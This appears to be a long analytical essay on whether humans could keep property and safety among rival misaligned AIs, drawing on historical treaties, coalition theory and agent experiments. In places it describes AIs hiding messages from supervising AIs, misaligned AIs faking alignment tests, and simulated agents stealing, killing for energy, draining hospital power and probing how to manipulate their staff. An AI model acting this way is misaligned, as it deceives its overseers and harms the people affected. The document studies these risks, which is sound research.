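*If Anyone Builds It* disputes the idea that robbing humans would make an AI look untrustworthy to other AIs. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. Two AIs could likewise agree on what belongs to each of them without treating slow, weak humans as the owners of most of Earth.

The comparison shows that a society can protect property well and still deny that protection to some creatures. But nobody ever thought the hen owned the eggs, while AIs would start out in a world where humans owned almost everything. If an AI bought a power plant from a person, its claim would depend on that person having owned the plant. Declaring that human ownership had never been real would therefore undermine many of the AIs' own claims. They could avoid this by recognizing every AI's property as of a certain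 date, but they would have to agree on the date, and some would be in the middle of buying things from people.

Hens also can't bargain or promise anything. Filan raises the harder case of pigs, which seem to understand that they don't want to die. People kill them anyway, without worrying that AIs might learn from the example. Assadi says that animals don't respect any rule against killing, so the arrangement wouldn't be mutual, and that most people have never considered how AIs will judge them. AIs, by contrast, will know from the start that stronger AIs are coming. This is a reasonable difference, but Filan notes that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians, even though they have thought about stronger minds more than almost anyone. Knowing that stronger minds might treat you the same way doesn't seem to change behavior much when the two cases are so loosely connected.

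The second comparison is a city where mice legally own most of the property and make the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. The human residents have to obey. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power, even though nobody could say when or how they would take it.

That prediction is surely right for mice, which would never notice if humans swapped the labels on the board. But people will write the first laws, choose how to train the first AIs, and be able to read a contract and complain when someone breaks it. A better comparison might be a child who inherits a throne. Louis XIV became king of France at the age of four, and the adults who governed for him eventually handed over power. Edward V of England was 12 when his uncle and protector took the crown in 1483, and he soon disappeared. So a weak owner can sometimes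 keep what the law gives him. But a child king becomes more capable every year, which gives his guardians a reason to treat him well, whereas humans would be falling further behind the AIs.

The advantages people have over mice are also greatest at the start. The right to write the first laws protects people much less if AIs later amend them.

### Treaties with Native American nations

The treaties between the United States and Native American nations are a test of whether rules protect a weaker party's property. The United States, the stronger side, put its promises in writing, and its own courts treated them as law.

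At first, the colonizing powers signed treaties because they couldn't defeat the Native nations, as the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains explains. The young United States also feared war. George Washington ordered the army to remove settlers from land that treaties guaranteed to tribes, according to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, but more kept coming. By 1786, ten nations and confederacies had formed an alliance in response.

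*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) treats the choice between fighting for land and bargaining for it as a matter of cost. Settlers who had to do their own fighting usually preferred to bargain. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* recounts that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. The government then built up a standing army during the Mexican War of the 1840s, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades.

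The terms of the treaties also became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, describes using a computer to compare the language of about 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911. The balance of power affected the terms much more than the procedure for making agreements did. In 1871, Congress stopped making treaties with tribes and gave the House of Representatives a say in later agreements, but this made little difference to the terms.

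The Cherokee did almost everything that might have earned them a place in the American system. Thomas Jefferson's government had encouraged tribes to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. The Cherokee did so and set up a government similar to the American one. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson didn't enforce it. In 1838, soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave, and perhaps 4,000 died.

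Assadi thinks removing the Cherokee was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because tribes farther west stopped trusting American promises and fought harder. That probably made later wars more expensive, but the United States won them and kept the land.

The Sioux had a stronger treaty, described in the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). Signed in 1868, it gave them the "absolute and undisturbed use" of a reservation that included the Black Hills. They couldn't lose any of it unless three-quarters of their adult men signed. In 1874, an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills. Two years later, the government got signatures from about 10 percent of the men in return for food rations, and in 1877 Congress took the hills anyway.

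In 1980, the Supreme Court decided that the government had taken the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877 and owed compensation. The decision came 103 years after the taking, too late for anyone who had needed the land to survive. The Sioux wanted the land instead and have refused the money, which has grown to more than $2 billion, according to Jace Weaver's introduction to the decision.

Other treaty rights were better protected. American Indian magazine's *1871* reports that when Congress ended treaty-making, it agreed to honor about 368 treaties already ratified. A century later, in 1974, a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to as much as half of the salmon that people could safely catch there. The treaties still had force because American courts took precedent seriously, and it helped that salmon were by then a tiny part of the country's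 wealth. By contrast, the Cherokee had owned good cotton land with gold on it, and the Sioux had owned the Black Hills.

While the United States broke its promises to tribes, white Americans' property remained among the safest in the world. This is the strongest evidence in this history against the idea that AIs would fear being next. Settlers in Ohio didn't conclude from the removal of the Cherokee that the army would soon take their farms. Other tribes did fear being next, but they were too weak to stop it.

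Assadi might reply that the settlers and tribes began as foreign nations, while AIs and humans would share one legal system from the start. He compares AIs to Amazon and humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who is far less organized than Amazon but safe from it. Sharing a legal system should help, but it isn't always enough. In 1942, the US government forced about 120,000 Japanese Americans, two-thirds of them citizens, from their homes, and many lost farms and shops. Other Americans could see that the order didn't apply to them and went on buying and selling property as before.

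AIs might still be more worried than those Americans were, because an AI can expect to become obsolete, while a settler in Ohio knew that he would never become Cherokee. The record suggests that AIs could deny property rights to humans for a long time without denying them to one another, unless many powerful AIs expected to lose their own rights in the same way.

### Giving AIs something to lose

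Some legal scholars want to make peace more valuable to AIs before any of them is strong enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law pushes humans and AIs toward a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. AI companies own their AIs and can switch them off or retrain them, so a misaligned AI has little to gain from obeying the law, and humans who understand this have a reason to attack first.

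Suppose that peace is worth 50 to each side. If one side attacks, it gets 60 and the other gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 20. Now suppose that trade would add 30 to the value of peace for both:

| What one side does | If the other stays peaceful | If the other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stays peaceful, without trade | 50 | 0 |
| Stays peaceful, with trade | 80 | 0 |
| Attacks | 60 | 20 |

Without trade, each side always does better by attacking. Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects peace then does better by keeping it, while a side that expects an attack should still attack.

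Trade requires a way to enforce promises. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. They expect a long series of small deals to give both sides a growing reason to stay peaceful. According to the abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little. Such a right gives an AI and a human no way to make each other richer.

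In the example, trade has to be worth more than 10 to each side. That seems likely while AIs need people to build and repair data centers, but less likely once robots can do the work. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on AIs still wanting something from humans. Assadi thinks people could live entirely on rent and dividends even if AIs wanted nothing from them, because AIs with savings of their own would want to keep property safe in general. But this again relies on AIs fearing that they would be next to lose their property, so it has the same weaknesses as before.

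It is also unclear who would pay to build an AI that could quit and keep its wages. Filan has wondered whether AI rights are a disguised way to pause AI development. Assadi suggests that a company might own a share of the AI's earnings, or train the AI to hand over its wages willingly. Filan points out that a company able to do that could presumably train the AI to leave humans alone too. Assadi expects early AIs to be fairly easy to align, but thinks later generations could drift away from their makers' goals. Property rights would then already be in place as a second safeguard when alignment failed.

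Hanson thinks people would lose little by freeing AIs. AIs are easy to copy, so competition would push their wages down to roughly the cost of running them, and owning one wouldn't be worth much more than hiring one. Humans could do well by owning land, hardware and shares instead. He thinks the main danger comes from refusing to free AIs out of fear, since enslaved AIs might revolt.

Rights could also help AIs gain the power to do without humans. An AI that can own property can buy chips, land and security, and one that saves more than people do will get richer than they are. As the human share of wealth shrank, robbing people would become less tempting, as in the earlier calculation, but people would also lose influence over the courts, taxes and police that protected them. Hanson accepts that humans might live comfortably but no longer run civilization.

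All of these proposals need AIs to have time to acquire property, sign contracts with people and come to depend on the courts before any AI could take everything by force. Assadi says that an AI able to kill everyone by itself and build advanced technology in three days would have no practical reason not to steal. His personal guess is that there is only a 5 to 10 percent chance of AI software improving itself in a sudden explosion. His argument for property rights gets weaker the faster AIs improve.

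## Whether humans could survive by siding with one AI against another

If the law couldn't protect people, they might seek protection from one of the AIs. An AI evenly matched with its rival might need human help enough to offer safety in return.

### How two votes can be worth as much as forty-nine

Suppose that A has 49 votes, B has 49 and C has 2, and that it takes 51 to win. Nobody can win alone, but any two can win together, so C is as useful an ally as A or B. The *Banzhaf index* measures a voter's power by counting the winning groups that would lose without that voter. There are two such groups for each voter here, so each has a third of the voting power, even though C has only 2 percent of the votes.

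C's power is fragile. If A wins over two of B's votes, it has 51 and can win alone. Adding more strong voters can also make C irrelevant. If three AIs have 33, 33 and 32 votes and humans have 2, any two AIs have a majority, and the humans' votes never change the outcome. Banzhaf objected to a real case like this in Nassau County, New York, where by his count the three smallest members of the county board had 5 of its 30 votes and no power.

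Humans would also have to act together. Suppose two AIs have 49 votes each and two groups of people have one vote each. An AI needs both groups to reach a majority of 51. If each group backs a different AI, the AIs tie at 50 and neither group decides the outcome.

In 1956, the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of which two members of a group of three will join forces. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) lists the theory's assumptions that the strong try to control the weak, that everyone would rather control two others than one, and that allies can combine their strength. The theory also assumes that if a strong member tries to force a weak one into a bad alliance, the other two will form a better one against the strong member.

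Suppose two AIs have a strength of 2 each and humans have a strength of 1. If the AIs team up, they are equals, and each controls only the humans. If one AI teams up with the humans instead, it controls both its rival and its weaker ally. Each AI therefore prefers the humans as an ally, and Caplow predicts that the humans will ally with one of them.

But the AI wants humans as allies because it can dominate them. In Shenoy's mathematical version of the theory, the AI gets two-thirds of the power in this alliance and the humans get one-third. Caplow also expects no alliance if one member is stronger than the other two combined, since the strongest member doesn't need help.

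Experiments partly support Caplow. *Temporary Coalitions in the Process of Coalition Formation* (Preston, 1964) describes an experiment by Vinacke and Arkoff in which 30 groups of three played a board game. Stronger players moved faster, and any two players could combine their strength if they agreed on how to split the prize. Weak players joined alliances about as often as Caplow predicted, but the stronger ally tended to take the larger share.

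Kelley and Arrowood then had people play 20 games with strengths of 4, 3 and 2. Any two players could beat the third, so all three were equally powerful. The players gradually learned this, and the weakest was no longer especially popular as an ally. AIs would probably recognize immediately that the players were equally powerful. Humans would still be as useful an ally as either AI in such a game, but no more useful.

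### Where the comparison with voting fails

In a vote, 51 beats 49 every time. In a fight, a small advantage usually makes only a small difference. The contest formula used earlier for AIs that seize human resources also shows what human help would be worth. Suppose again that the AIs have 49 units each and humans have 2:

| | AI's chance of winning with human help | Its chance if humans help its rival |
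|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Fight, *m* = 10 | 60% | 40% |
| Fight, *m* = 2 | 52% | 48% |
| Fight, *m* = 1 | 51% | 49% |

When *m* is 1, human help is worth at most 2 percent of whatever the AIs are fighting over. An AI usually can't take someone's vote by force, but it might be able to take a power plant. It has a reason to bargain with the plant's owners only if the plant works better with their cooperation, or if seizing it would take a lot of resources.

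The AIs could also join forces. Suppose the three voters are dividing 100 units. A offers humans 10 to support it, B offers them 20, and the bidding continues. This is good for humans until A and B agree to take 50 units each. Humans could try to break up that deal by offering A 60, but B could then make another offer. The bargaining might in principle never settle, but the AIs could end it by binding themselves to their deal before humans replied. They would also probably talk to each other far more often than to people, as *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues.

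Finally, people may be unable to tell an honest offer from a dishonest one. An AI that means to keep its word might promise humans 5 percent of its winnings, while one that plans to cheat can promise 50 percent because it will never hand anything over. If people accept the highest offer, they will choose the AI that plans to cheat. They could ask for resources in advance, but an AI that won the war might be able to take them back.

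People can choose badly even when nobody is lying. In Preston's own experiment, 40 groups played 30 games each. Players could abandon their allies and did so in many games, though most alliances held. Players who joined the weaker of their two opponents scored higher than those who joined the stronger. But most began by choosing the stronger, and players Preston had told to be competitive kept doing so. People might likewise side with the most powerful AI, even though it needs them least.

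Some people hope to avoid this problem by making AIs supervise each other and rewarding them for reporting plots, a plan described in the post *A Common-Sense Case*. Humans would have the advantage of going first, since they decide where each AI runs and what it sees. But the post argues that AIs could hide messages in ordinary text, and the first message a supervising AI found might persuade it to join the plot. One reader replied that an AI can't easily conspire if it handles a single request and then forgets it. That would be a real obstacle, but an AI running a long project or fighting a war would need to remember much more.

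### Siam between two empires

Siam, now Thailand, is probably the best example of a weak country that survived between strong rivals. It never became a colony, even though in the nineteenth century Britain took Burma to its west and much of Malaya to its south, and France took Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos to its east.

Siam's kings made concessions early. In 1855, the country signed a treaty that limited its taxes on British imports to 3 percent and let British subjects avoid Siamese courts. It later hired advisers from several European countries and reorganized its government, which gave foreigners fewer excuses to take over.

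Rivalry between Britain and France helped Siam survive, but it didn't give Siam a reliable ally. When French gunboats forced their way to Bangkok in 1893, Siam hoped for British support, but Britain advised it to accept France's terms. Siam gave up its claims to the land east of the Mekong River. In 1896, Britain and France agreed not to send troops into central Siam without each other's consent. Siam took no part in the agreement. Britain and France wanted to keep their colonies apart because a shared border would have been expensive to defend.

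The agreement covered only the center of the country. Siam gave up more land to France in 1904 and 1907, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. By some estimates it lost nearly half of the territory it had claimed, although it had ruled much of what it lost only loosely. Siam was arguably both a buffer state and a case of "gradual piecemeal consumption", the two alternatives in the title of a 1964 article by Frank Barton that Menon and Snyder cite in *Buffer zones*.

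Two AIs might also want a gap between them. Britain and France benefited from having a Siamese government that could keep order between their colonies, but AIs could leave the gap empty or fill it with sensors, so they might have no use for the people who lived in it.

### The Iroquois after one side won

The Iroquois, a confederacy of five and later six nations in what is now New York State, lived between French Canada and the British colonies. In 1701, they made peace with France and its Native allies, and at about the same time renewed their friendship with the English. Over the next half century, both empires gave them guns, cloth and other gifts to win their support or at least keep them neutral. The Iroquois were strong enough to matter in a war, and each empire feared they would join the other.

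Hundreds of Iroquois did fight, helping the British capture Fort Niagara from the French in 1759. France lost Canada the next year. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, then cut back on gifts and restricted the supply of gunpowder, because he no longer had to compete with the French for Native allies.

Native nations still had some power. Many of them, including the Seneca, one of the Iroquois nations, attacked British forts in 1763, and the British became more generous again. But with France no longer there to make a better offer, this power came from being able to start an expensive war.

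During the American Revolution, the Iroquois again had two sides to choose from, and they split, with most supporting Britain. In 1779, an American army destroyed at least 40 of their towns and the crops. Britain made peace in 1783 and gave up its claim to their land in a treaty that didn't mention them.

Most of the Oneida, another Iroquois nation, had helped the Americans, who won the war and promised to protect Oneida land. Their reservation covered about 300,000 acres in 1788, but New York State and private buyers acquired nearly all of it. By 1920, the Oneida held only 32 acres.

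A reader of *A Common-Sense Case* argues that choosing the right colonizer still made a difference. The reader thinks the Cherokee did much better than the Susquehannock and the Pequot, partly because of their alliances, but accepts that colonized peoples didn't generally end up better off. This seems fair. A good choice could give a people valuable extra decades, but the winning colonizer's promises became less reliable once it had no rival.

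### Whether states between rivals survive

Siam and the Iroquois are only two cases. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, tested whether states between rivals are generally safer or in more danger. She expected more danger, even if both rivals would prefer the state between them to survive. Each rival fears that the other will conquer that state first and become stronger, and neither can credibly promise not to. Two AIs would be in the same position if each grabbed human resources to keep the other from getting them.

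According to Knowt's study notes on *State Death in the International System*, 50 of the 202 states that existed after 1816 died, 35 of them violently. The paper counted a state as dead if it lost control of its foreign policy to another state. It counted a state as a buffer if it lay between two long-standing rivals that were not separated by an ocean.

Fazal used event history analysis, which estimates how a state's characteristics affect its chance of dying in a given year if it has survived until then. She accounted for each state's power and alliances, and for whether the year was after 1945. According to the notes, buffer states were about 2.4 times as likely as others to die violently, and 3.1 times as likely to die in any way.

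This difference adds up over time. Suppose an ordinary state has a 0.2 percent chance of dying violently each year. A buffer state would then have a 0.48 percent chance. Over a century, the risk would be 18 percent for the ordinary state and 38 percent for the buffer state.

Power and alliances didn't reliably predict which states survived, which is discouraging for people who hope an ally would save them. But states may look for allies mainly when they are already in danger, which could hide some of the benefit of alliances.

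Another possible explanation is that buffer states die because the rivals around them fight over land. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, find that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicts state death. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) tests whether such disputes explain the deaths of buffer states and finds no support for that explanation, but strong support for Fazal's original claim. It also finds that buffer states lose more wars. The evidence that buffer states are in unusual danger is therefore fairly good, even if territorial disputes add to that danger.

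Violent state death almost stopped after 1945, when the risk fell to about 6 percent of its earlier level, according to Knowt's figures. Possible reasons include a norm against conquest, the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the growing difficulty of occupying a country. AIs might not share the norm, and an AI with enough robots could occupy a country easily.

Fazal counted a state only if it had at least half a million people and other governments recognized it. This excludes the Iroquois and many of the weakest peoples, who are the closest match for humans facing much stronger AIs. However, the people of a dead state usually survive, so the findings are mostly about whether humans would keep control of their future and less about whether they would go extinct.

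Fazal's later book, *State Death*, finds that buffer states can survive in rare cases, when something limits their neighbors' resources or reasons to attack. Efremova's *Small States in Great Power Politics* (2019) argues that a small state between two rivals can sometimes ease their rivalry. Humans who eased a rivalry between AIs would face less danger from crossfire, but the AIs would also be less distracted by each other.

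### If every AI is misaligned

An AI that doesn't care about people will protect them only in exchange for something. At present, they have a lot to offer:

| What humans have | Why an AI would need it | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | People run the factories and build the machines in them | Factories that robots can run and repair |
| Electricity | People own and maintain the power plants and grids | The AI's own power supply |
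| Legal standing | People can own property and sign contracts for an AI | Legal rights for AIs, or an AI strong enough to ignore the law |
| Physical work | People can install, repair and build things that robots can't | Cheaper and more capable robots |

Some of these would be more useful in a negotiation than others. Cutting off electricity could stop a data center within hours, once its backup generators ran out of fuel. Refusing to make new chips would take much longer to hurt an AI, since its existing chips could run for years. But a power plant is much easier to build than an advanced chip factory, so humans would probably lose their advantage in electricity first.

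Humans could lose their advantage in legal standing through a change in law, without any new machines. If governments gave AIs the right to own property and make contracts, as Salib and Goldstein propose, AIs would no longer need people to do these things for them. Peaceful trade might become easier, but humans would have less to offer AIs in exchange.

The value of human work depends on what it would cost to replace. If a robot can do a repair for $200 an hour, an AI should be willing to pay a human up to $200 an hour. If the robot's cost falls to $10, the human can charge at most $10, even with the same skills.

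An AI also doesn't need all of humanity to cooperate. Suppose ten countries can each supply the chips it wants. If nine refuse, the tenth can get a very good deal by selling. Each country is tempted to sell, and if they compete, the price could fall to little more than the chips cost to make. Humans would be in a much stronger position if they negotiated together, but governments have often found that difficult.

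The hardest part is getting an AI to keep its promise once it no longer needs help. If an AI needs people for ten years and promises to protect them for a hundred, it has no selfish reason to continue after year ten, unless breaking the promise would frighten someone else it needs. While people still had power, they could insist on getting something useful, such as strong defenses of their own, and refuse to build the robots that would replace them. An AI with a rival might agree to such terms for a while, but it would also have a reason to look for a supplier who asked for less.

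Taking sides would also make humans a target. A rival AI that had ignored a chip factory would have good reason to destroy it once the factory began supplying its enemy. In the truel, the weakest player does best by missing on purpose and letting the others fight. Humans could do the same only if they could keep their factories and power plants out of the war.

### If some AIs are aligned

An aligned AI would protect people even if they had nothing to sell, so a mixed population of AIs could be much safer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. A single winner would then probably be misaligned, but if there are many AIs, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can speak up for humans.

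If each AI independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 percent with ten AIs and more than 99 percent with 50. But companies use similar training methods and data, so they may all succeed or all fail at aligning their AIs. If there is a 10 percent chance that every AI is aligned and a 90 percent chance that none is, having 50 AIs is no safer than having one.

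A few aligned AIs might also be too weak to help. Suppose ten of 100 equally strong AIs are aligned. If the other 90 split into two hostile groups of 45, the aligned AIs are in C's position in the original vote, and either group would need them to get a majority. If the 90 stay together, they don't need the aligned AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humans to small countries that gain influence by joining larger coalitions, a strategy that also works best when no single bloc dominates.

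The forum reply about partly aligned AIs is more optimistic. In its scenario, these AIs would band together around humanity as a *Schelling point*, an option that parties choose without discussing it because it stands out, and the misaligned AIs might then form a coalition against them.

Suppose, for example, that ten AIs each care 20 percent about human wellbeing and 80 percent about a strange goal that none of the others share. If they agree to give every AI's goals equal weight, each strange goal gets 8 percent and human wellbeing gets 20 percent. Human wellbeing gets the largest single share because it is the only goal the AIs have in common.

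This depends on the AIs caring about the same thing. One might want people to be free, another to make them smile constantly, and a third to preserve records of them. Those goals wouldn't add up to 20 percent for human wellbeing as people understand it. AIs trained in similar ways could also share a goal that has nothing to do with people, such as getting high scores on tests. If each cared 30 percent about that, the coalition would probably form around test scores instead.

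The reply's comparison with the Allies leaves out the Soviet Union, which did much of the fighting against Germany and wasn't a democracy. Poland's history shows that a weak country's friends can win a war without being able to protect it from one of their own allies. Britain and France entered the war after Germany invaded Poland, but Poland spent the decades after the victory under Soviet domination.

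*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that people might get a tenth of the universe if one AI in ten were good, but it rejects the assumption that one in ten could be. It argues that good goals are a narrow target, which is very hard to hit because developers grow AIs through training instead of designing their goals directly. A good AI would have to keep wanting free and happy people after it became powerful, not just tell its developers that it cared about them.

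More AIs would help very little if each were unlikely enough to be aligned. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance, the chance that a thousand of them included at least one aligned AI would be only 0.1 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein chose their 10 percent figure to illustrate their argument and didn't estimate it from evidence, so the disagreement depends mainly on how hard alignment is and much less on the number of AIs.

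A tenth of the AIs might not be able to negotiate for even a tenth of the universe, because their share would depend partly on how they would do in a war. In the contest formula, a group with 10 percent of the strength has a 10 percent chance of beating the rest if *m* is 1, but only about a 1 percent chance if *m* is 2. In the second case, the others would have much less reason to offer them a tenth.

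People would also have to work out which AIs were aligned. Suppose one in ten is aligned, and a test passes every aligned AI and 20 percent of the misaligned ones. An AI that passes then has a 36 percent chance of being aligned. If misaligned AIs are good enough at pretending that 90 percent of them pass, the chance is only 11 percent, barely better than choosing at random. An aligned AI might be able to expose the impostors, but they could accuse it of lying, and people would still have to decide which to believe.

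## How today's AI agents behave when resources are scarce

An AI that passes a test alone may behave differently when it has rivals. The most striking example comes from *Emergence World*, a set of simulated towns that Emergence AI described in May 2026. The company sells agent software, so it isn't a neutral source.

### Five simulated towns

Emergence AI built five copies of the same town and put ten AI agents in each. Language models ran the agents, which chose their own actions and kept memories and diaries. Each agent had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and had to earn energy to stay alive. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents had commands for punching, intimidating and setting fires. The towns differed only in which models ran the agents.

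| Model | Crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Town died out after about four days |
| Mixture of models | 352 | Seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime still rising after 15 days |

The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day while they lasted. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke any rules but failed to do what they needed to survive. In the mixed town, crime leveled off once seven of the ten agents had died and few were left to commit any.

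The Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but in the mixed town they stole and used intimidation. Emergence AI suggests that they picked up these habits from the other agents to compete or survive. The crime totals don't show whether they were copying their neighbors or defending themselves. Someone who tested Claude only among its own copies would have missed this behavior. The change also weakens the hope that a few aligned AIs would protect people in a world of misaligned ones.

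The towns also give some support to the premise that rival AIs would attack each other. Ten copies of Gemini presumably reasoned in similar ways, and they still fought. But the fights were crimes by individuals, not wars between powerful blocs with different goals. The figures come from one run of each town, which Emergence AI chose as representative of several. The company doesn't claim that the choice of model caused the differences between towns.

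### Killing for energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested a simpler situation, with two agents side by side on a grid with no food. Each agent started with 20 units of energy and lost at least one every turn. Either could share energy with the other, or kill it and take its energy.

| Model | Trials with an attack | With one sentence saying it was a game |
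|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

One agent sent its victim an apology before attacking. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, shared its energy in 83 percent of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, neither of them small, never attacked. The percentages they report are all multiples of one-sixth, so they probably ran about six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the normal prompt, and in one of six when an added sentence told it that it was a player in a simulation game. If that sentence had no effect, a gap this large would still appear by chance about 8 percent of the time.

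If the effect is real, it is hard to interpret. Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o attacked less in a game because its survival no longer seemed to be at stake. It could also have been playing a character suggested by its instructions, a desperate survivor in one case and a good sport in the other. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that language models debating each other hardly seemed competitive until a prompt stressed competition. Experiments like these may therefore show how models act out a story as much as what they would do with real power plants.

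In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always went for it when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when the path crossed deadly poison. An AI this inclined to protect itself might kill a weak neighbor but avoid a war with an equal, leaving it free to deal with humans.

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied how scarce food was. Sixteen agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could gather food, trade or attack each other for up to 60 turns. The more food each agent needed per turn, the sooner it would starve.

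| Food needed per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two games) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that agents cooperate most under medium pressure. That conclusion depends heavily on a single game with 29 trades, because only the easiest setting was run twice.

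Scarcity seems to have reduced fighting, but mostly because agents died sooner. Attacks made up about 12 percent of all actions when agents needed 2 units of food and 9 percent when they needed 7. The agents also both fought and made deals. In the game with the most trades, they attacked each other twice as often as they traded. AIs could similarly fight over one power plant while agreeing to divide another.

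Whether agents attack each other may also depend on what they compete for. In one game with different rules, they needed only 2 units of food but competed for partners to reproduce with, and no agent attacked another.

### Overloading a shared resource

AIs can also cause trouble without attacking each other, if they all try to use the same resource at once. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), the physicist Neil Johnson had seven agents repeatedly choose whether to use a resource that could serve only a limited number of them, like cars at a charging station. The resource overloaded if too many tried to use it, and none of the agents knew the limit.

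Each agent ran a small language model that predicted how many agents would try next. A separate program turned this prediction into the agent's probability of trying. In some versions, the agents could learn from experience whether to follow their model's prediction or do the opposite.

When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, using different models and letting them learn caused more overloads than having simple agents try to use it at random. When it could serve more than half, the same changes reduced overloads to nearly zero.

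Johnson also let the agents form groups. They usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. When one group tried to use the resource, the other tended to hold back. A group of three overloads a resource with room for two but not one with room for four. Forming groups still helped when the resource was scarce, because it prevented even larger herds.

When the resource had room for only one agent, it overloaded in about 92 percent of rounds, but agents that followed their models' predictions still won 84 percent of the time. An agent also won if it held back during an overload, so these agents must have won at least three-quarters of their rounds by holding back, benefiting, like Ann in the truel, from staying out of the way.

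This experiment is relevant to the premise that fighting AIs would spare bystanders. Johnson gives the example of hospital devices that share a wireless channel, where an overload could delay an urgent alert. The patient would suffer even though no device had attacked another. But the models were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They also didn't make the final decisions, and Johnson built the ability to form groups into the program. Johnson reports that Mori and colleagues tested much larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same game and found that the larger models did worse.

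None of these simulated worlds include humans. The closest thing to bystanders is the staff running *Emergence World*, where one agent began testing whether its billboard posts could manipulate them. To learn whether rivalry among AI agents protects humans, we need experiments in which that rivalry can harm a third party.

### Taking power from hospitals

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) comes closest to testing this question. Four agents running the same model had to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery or take 10 from a power grid. The agents were told that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that using it was forbidden and would directly harm people.

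Some models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never took power from the grid, while others did so often. When power was scarce, the four agents running Qwen 2.5 72B drew on the grid an average of 31 times per game, out of a possible 52. Each could have survived by taking 2.5 units from the battery. Mohammadi and Yavari describe logs in which agents emptied the battery within two turns and then started using the grid.

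Scarcity explains only part of the agents' behavior. When the Qwen agents started with enough power to survive without taking any more, they still used the grid about 20 times per game. Only five of the 11 models changed their behavior significantly depending on whether power was scarce or plentiful.

These results support the idea that AIs competing for electricity would take it from humans if it were easy to reach. A single agent could have used the grid at most 13 times in a game, so the four Qwen agents together did more than twice as much harm as one could have done. The agents hardly interfered with each other, in the sense of interference used earlier for predators.

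The agents didn't interfere with each other partly because the game gave them no way to attack one another, so we can't tell from it whether fighting would have distracted them from the grid. A proper test would add an attack command and compare how much power the agents took from humans with and without it. None of the experiments described here does this.

The models in this study are also old, and small changes to their instructions changed their behavior a lot. When Mohammadi and Yavari added messages describing a feeling of guilt after each use of the grid, Gemini 2.0 Flash cut its use from 69 to 15 percent of turns. Such a dramatic warning may also have made the game resemble a story about temptation.

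### Competing for customers and attention

Companies already use AI to compete for customers, so people are the resource being contested. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how this kind of competition affects a model. They had two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played an audience of 20 different people and chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and the audience's comments, and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content.

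| Percentage of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone.

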